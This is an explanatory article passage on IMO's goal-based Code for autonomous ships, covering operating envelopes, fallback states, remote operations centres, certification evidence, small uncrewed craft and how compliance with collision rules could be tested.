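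In the resolution adopting the Code, IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships "as far as practicable". Much of the Code would make little sense on a 5-metre craft. For example, under the Code, people the ship rescues should have safe accommodation until they reach land, which a surfboard-shaped craft cannot provide.

### Goals instead of measurements

The IMO calls the Code *goal-based*. Each chapter on a ship function, such as navigation, starts with a goal, breaks it down into functional requirements, and usually lists the expected performance for each. The structure for avoiding collisions is shown below.

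| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Safe navigation |
| Functional requirement | A means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings |
| Expected performance | Timely changes of course or speed, within safe operating limits |
| Expected performance | Action that follows from an assessment of the risk |
| Expected performance | No new situation with an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment |

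None of these lines contains a distance, a time or a failure rate. The Code defines an intolerable risk as one that is "neither negligible nor tolerable", which doesn't give designers a threshold. The general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which is also not given as a number.

The last line of the table also leaves out people in the water. The risk assessment chapter has a similar gap, since it begins with risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself. Elsewhere the Code defines hazards as threats to human life in general and requires designers to minimise threats to human life and other ships. A careful reviewer would therefore expect an assessment to include rowers and swimmers, but a company that followed only the sentence on risk assessment could omit them.

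### Operating limits and fallback states

Under the Code, a ship's *operational envelope* covers the area, weather, traffic, radio coverage and division of work between people and software. Each automated function should also be able to detect whether it is still inside its own operating domain.

A function can leave its domain while the ship stays within its envelope. For example, if fog makes the cameras useless but the ship can still navigate safely by radar at a lower speed, it is in a *degraded state* and may continue. If the radar also fails, the ship has left its envelope and should enter a predefined *fallback state*. If it cannot, the operators turn to a contingency plan.

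The company chooses the fallback, which could be anchoring, holding position or creeping ahead. The fallback must be testable, and the company has to assess its risks. The ship should also be able to enter it without a working link to shore. Depending on the assessment, the ship may need several independent fallbacks at any time. This is sensible because a manoeuvre that is safe in one place can be dangerous in another. Anchoring does not work in very deep water, and stopping in a shipping lane blocks other ships. Pulling over was a similar mistake for Cruise's car in San Francisco, which had a pedestrian underneath.

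IMO's template for the envelope suggests stating a traffic limit as a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. A ship could stay within that limit and still meet a rowing regatta, because only ships count towards it.

### The lookout, the remote centre and the master

The COLREGs require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. The Code requires ships to comply with the COLREGs, and adds that an autonomous navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", which means continuously monitoring and analysing the surroundings and predicting what will happen. The Code sets no minimum detection range or object size, so unless a government asks for more, a company could argue that radar is adequate even though it often misses kayaks.

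People on shore may keep the watch from a *remote operations centre*. The centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, and its operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers. The operators should receive enough accurate and timely information to make every decision needed for safe operation. The arrangement on Lake Erie, where the pilot was at home and the cameras were off, would not have met this requirement.

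A government may also treat a remote centre as if it were directly connected to the ship's bridge, so that bridge watchkeeping rules can apply to it. According to IMO's report of the debate, one delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of remote centres to decide this.

The Code sets no limit on how many ships a centre or an operator may supervise. A centre with several ships needs a staffing document for each and a combined plan for its watches. Adding a second ship may require the approval to be reviewed. Governments will have to judge these plans with little evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that operators did worse with three vessels than with one, which suggests caution.

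Operators must be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. They should also have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take responsibility. These requirements can conflict, because a person may be able to take the controls in one second but need another 20 seconds to work out why the ship is turning.

Every ship must have a human master, who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one in charge at a time. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. Software that found a quicker route through a bathing area therefore could not adopt it alone, though a master who cares mostly about arriving on time might approve it.

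The ship and the centre should keep enough data to reconstruct what the software decided, and keep it for at least 30 days so that investigators can request it. The NOAA craft's video recorder was off when the motor boat hit the craft.

### The evidence behind a certificate

Suppose a company wants to run a 90-metre container ship between two countries, steered by software, with its operators ashore. The company applies to the government whose flag the ship flies. The application process has five steps, which may overlap.

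| Step | Main evidence | Example for this ship |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | A concept of operations and a first risk assessment | The route, the wind limit and the tasks of the software |
| Design approval | A full risk assessment, a division of tasks, a list of departures from existing rules and a test plan | Who takes over when fishing boats block the channel |
| Testing | Results from simulators and from the water | Engineers cut the satellite link and check that the ship enters its fallback |
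| Final approval | Final designs, and a summary linking each test to a requirement | The government checks that the tests covered the risks in the assessment |
| Operation | Regular surveys, and a new risk assessment after relevant changes | The centre wants to add a second ship |

The test plan has to cover wrong and unexpected inputs as well as equipment faults. Simulation can contribute, but it should not replace full-scale tests. The resulting certificate normally lasts up to five years, with surveys during that period. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require an extra survey.

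The ship may start working during its tests under a provisional certificate, which limits it to a stated period and area. The company should add layers of protection during this time, and its test plan should ensure that testing creates no new hazards. In the Baltimore test, the team instead switched off the boat's collision avoidance so that it would not disturb the test.

Like the safety case for a self-driving car, this process covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. If nobody lists rowers, later steps may not add them.

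### What do classification societies ask for?

Classification societies are private bodies that write technical rules for ships, inspect ships and certify those that meet the rules. Governments often authorise the societies to issue official certificates too, and the Code allows this. Shipowners pay for the inspections, so a society has to be strict with its own customers.

For computer systems, the Code refers to requirements agreed by the International Association of Classification Societies. One of them, E22, sorts systems by what would happen if they failed. Steering and propulsion controls belong in the highest category because a failure could immediately endanger people. The classification society reviews the maker's documents, attends tests and checks how the maker controls software changes. Two other requirements, E26 and E27, cover resisting and recovering from cyberattacks.

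These rules work well for catching software that does not do what its maker specified, but less well for finding faults in the specification itself, such as a detector with no category for kayaks. To find those faults, the classification society needs separate evidence, including trials with the small boats that the ship will meet.

The classification societies do not expect people to disappear from ship operations soon. In *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, a vice-president of the American society ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people, on board or ashore. In *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the Norwegian society DNV calls the Code's adoption a key milestone in helping regulation keep up with technology. Both societies have a commercial interest in certifying autonomous ships.

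### When will the Code become binding?

IMO (2026) has published this timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary Code takes effect |
| December 2026 | A working group is due to design the trial phase |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory version |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory version |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory version enters into force |

MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the voluntary period as lasting at least two years, but under this timetable it will last five and a half, until 2032. Several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group agreed that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

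The trial phase should supply evidence for the mandatory version, but in May the working group ran out of time to discuss how. It left the December session to decide what operators should report, in what form, and where IMO should store the data.

Governments will learn little from accidents alone by 2030. In a typical year, fewer than one large ship in 1,000 sinks or is otherwise a total loss. By the rule of three, showing that autonomous ships are below that rate would take about 3,000 ship-years without a loss. A hundred ships working for four years would provide 400. IMO says there are still few crewless or remotely operated ships, and Japan's large trial programme reported only four vessels and two remote centres. Governments would learn more from reports of near misses, operator takeovers and fallbacks, if operators record them in the same way.

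### Rules for craft of about five metres

The third edition of Britain's national code for commercial workboats under 24 metres took effect in December 2023. It includes an annex on remotely operated vessels without a crew, so a craft the size of X18 can come under detailed safety rules in Britain. Uncrewed vessels must also transmit on AIS, as CHIRP notes. MAIB has not yet published its conclusions on how the rules applied to the North Sea collision.

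The United States had no comparable scheme for small uncrewed craft when the NTSB reported on Lake Erie in October 2026. The navigation rules apply to vessels of every size, so an operator still has to arrange a proper lookout, but nobody has to approve the arrangement before launch. Federal rules generally require AIS on commercial vessels only from 65 feet (19.8 metres). SOLAS requires it on passenger ships and on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, so it also excludes small uncrewed craft.

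The NTSB called for standards on visibility, collision avoidance and monitoring. The table shows how each relates to the accident and gives an example of what a standard might contain.

| Subject | What happened on Lake Erie | What a standard could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | About 30 centimetres of hull showed above the water | The height of a flag and light, a radar reflector and a horn |
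| Collision avoidance | The craft could not decide to give way | A tested ability to give way, or a ban on working alone in busy water |
| Monitoring | The pilot was at home with the cameras off | Working cameras, a response time and a limit on craft per pilot |

A visibility standard is the easiest to put into numbers. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers about 310 metres in 30 seconds, so an uncrewed craft would have to be noticeable from that distance to give the boat's driver 30 seconds' warning. The MASS Code contains no such rule, probably because people on other boats can easily see a 90-metre ship. Applying the Code to small craft would therefore not address what the NTSB considered the main problem on Lake Erie.

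The NTSB can only recommend rules, and the Coast Guard, which can make them, has so far mostly given advice. Operators can legally ignore the Coast Guard's recommendation to notify port authorities. The Coast Guard officer in charge of a port can order a vessel to move or stop when conditions are hazardous, but this helps only if the officer knows the vessel is there. Requiring notice would be a simple first step, and in Baltimore it would have given the port authorities a chance to warn the rowing club.

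### What would prove compliance with the COLREGs?

The maker of the boat in the Baltimore collision claimed that its boats comply with the COLREGs but gave no standard for judging compliance. The MASS Code requires compliance but does not describe a test for it either.

Before testing, somebody has to settle how software should apply the rules, including what angle separates a head-on meeting from a crossing and whether detecting a ship with a sensor counts as seeing it. The rules on who gives way apply when vessels are "in sight of one another", which the COLREGs define as one being able to observe the other visually. When vessels are not in sight of each other in fog, a different rule applies and neither has a right to hold its course. If a boat detects a ship by thermal camera or lidar through mist that a person could not see through, it is unclear which set of rules it should follow.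 If the boat follows one set and the ship's crew follows the other, the crew may expect the boat to turn while the boat holds its course.

To be 95% confident that a boat breaks the rules in fewer than 1% of encounters, a tester needs to observe about 300 encounters in a row without a violation. A rule must have applied in each of these encounters, because counting the others made Müller and colleagues' simulated ships look much more compliant than they were.

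A boat with a good average could also perform poorly at night or in one kind of encounter. Testing head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters separately, by day and night and in calm and rough water, gives 12 combinations, which together require 3,600 encounters. A boat that met ten relevant vessels a day would need about a year to complete them, and during that time its maker could not change the software in any way that affected the result. In practice a maker would run most of the encounters in a simulator and repeat a sample on the water.

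Rules that require a vessel to act in ample time and with good seamanship need human judges. A panel of experienced mariners could watch recordings of the boat, mixed with recordings of human crews, and decide whether each vessel complied. If the judges did not know which vessels were autonomous, their ratings would also provide the comparison with conventional ships that the Code calls for. The judges would sometimes disagree, and those cases would show which situations are too unclear for a simple pass or fail.

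Perception needs separate tests, because a boat that follows every rule in a simulator, where it receives perfect positions, may still fail to notice a scull on the water. Testers would have to send real sculls, kayaks and sailing boats across its path, in waves and low sun. They would also need to test whether it detects swimmers, although the COLREGs do not cover them.

Software may need more thorough testing than human officers receive, although officers who have passed examinations and served time at sea still break the rules. Examiners can reasonably expect a person who explains a rule correctly to recognise an unfamiliar kind of boat, but they have less reason to expect this of software, which can fail in strange ways and may repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet.

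It would be more honest for a maker to report which encounters it tested, in what conditions, against which kinds of vessel, and how often the boat failed than to call the boat "COLREGs-compliant". A harbour authority could then compare the tests with its own traffic.

### Flexible goals or measurable tests?

The case for regulating by goals rather than prescriptive rules is strongest for large ships. A ferry route, an ocean crossing and a harbour tug need different sensors and fallbacks, and a fixed number that suits one may be useless for another. For example, 900-metre safety circles work at sea but not on a river. So few autonomous ships are in service that many numbers chosen now would be guesses. The IMO also wants to avoid accidentally creating barriers to new technology, which a rule prescribing one type of radar could do.

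But judging whether a ship meets a goal is difficult. Two governments could read "adequate", "timely" and "ample" differently and certify ships with very different abilities. Owners can often choose which country's flag their ship flies, so they may prefer the more lenient one. During the debate in May, delegations warned that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee these ships. A government without specialists can check whether a ship stopped within 200 metres much more easily than it can assess a long argument about tolerable risk.

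Measurable tests share the weaknesses of track tests for cars, and passing them may come to seem sufficient.

Governments could combine the two approaches by keeping goals for the ship as a whole and setting minimum figures for a few abilities that every vessel needs, such as detecting a small boat, stopping, and handing control to a person. The figures could depend on the vessel's speed and stopping distance. For example, a boat that needs 22 metres to stop at 6 knots might have to recognise a kayak and a floating dummy from at least 44 metres. If it did so in all 60 test runs, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fail less than 5% of the time in those conditions.

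This suits small craft particularly well, because their makers often sell many boats of one design and their operators may have no staff to write a concept of operations. A tester could do the 60 runs in a harbour in a few days and repeat some of them after each major software update. Such a test would not have helped in Baltimore, where the avoidance system was off. To prevent cases like that, the certificate would have to forbid running the boat without either a working avoidance system or a nearby crew that can stop it and is large enough to keep watch.
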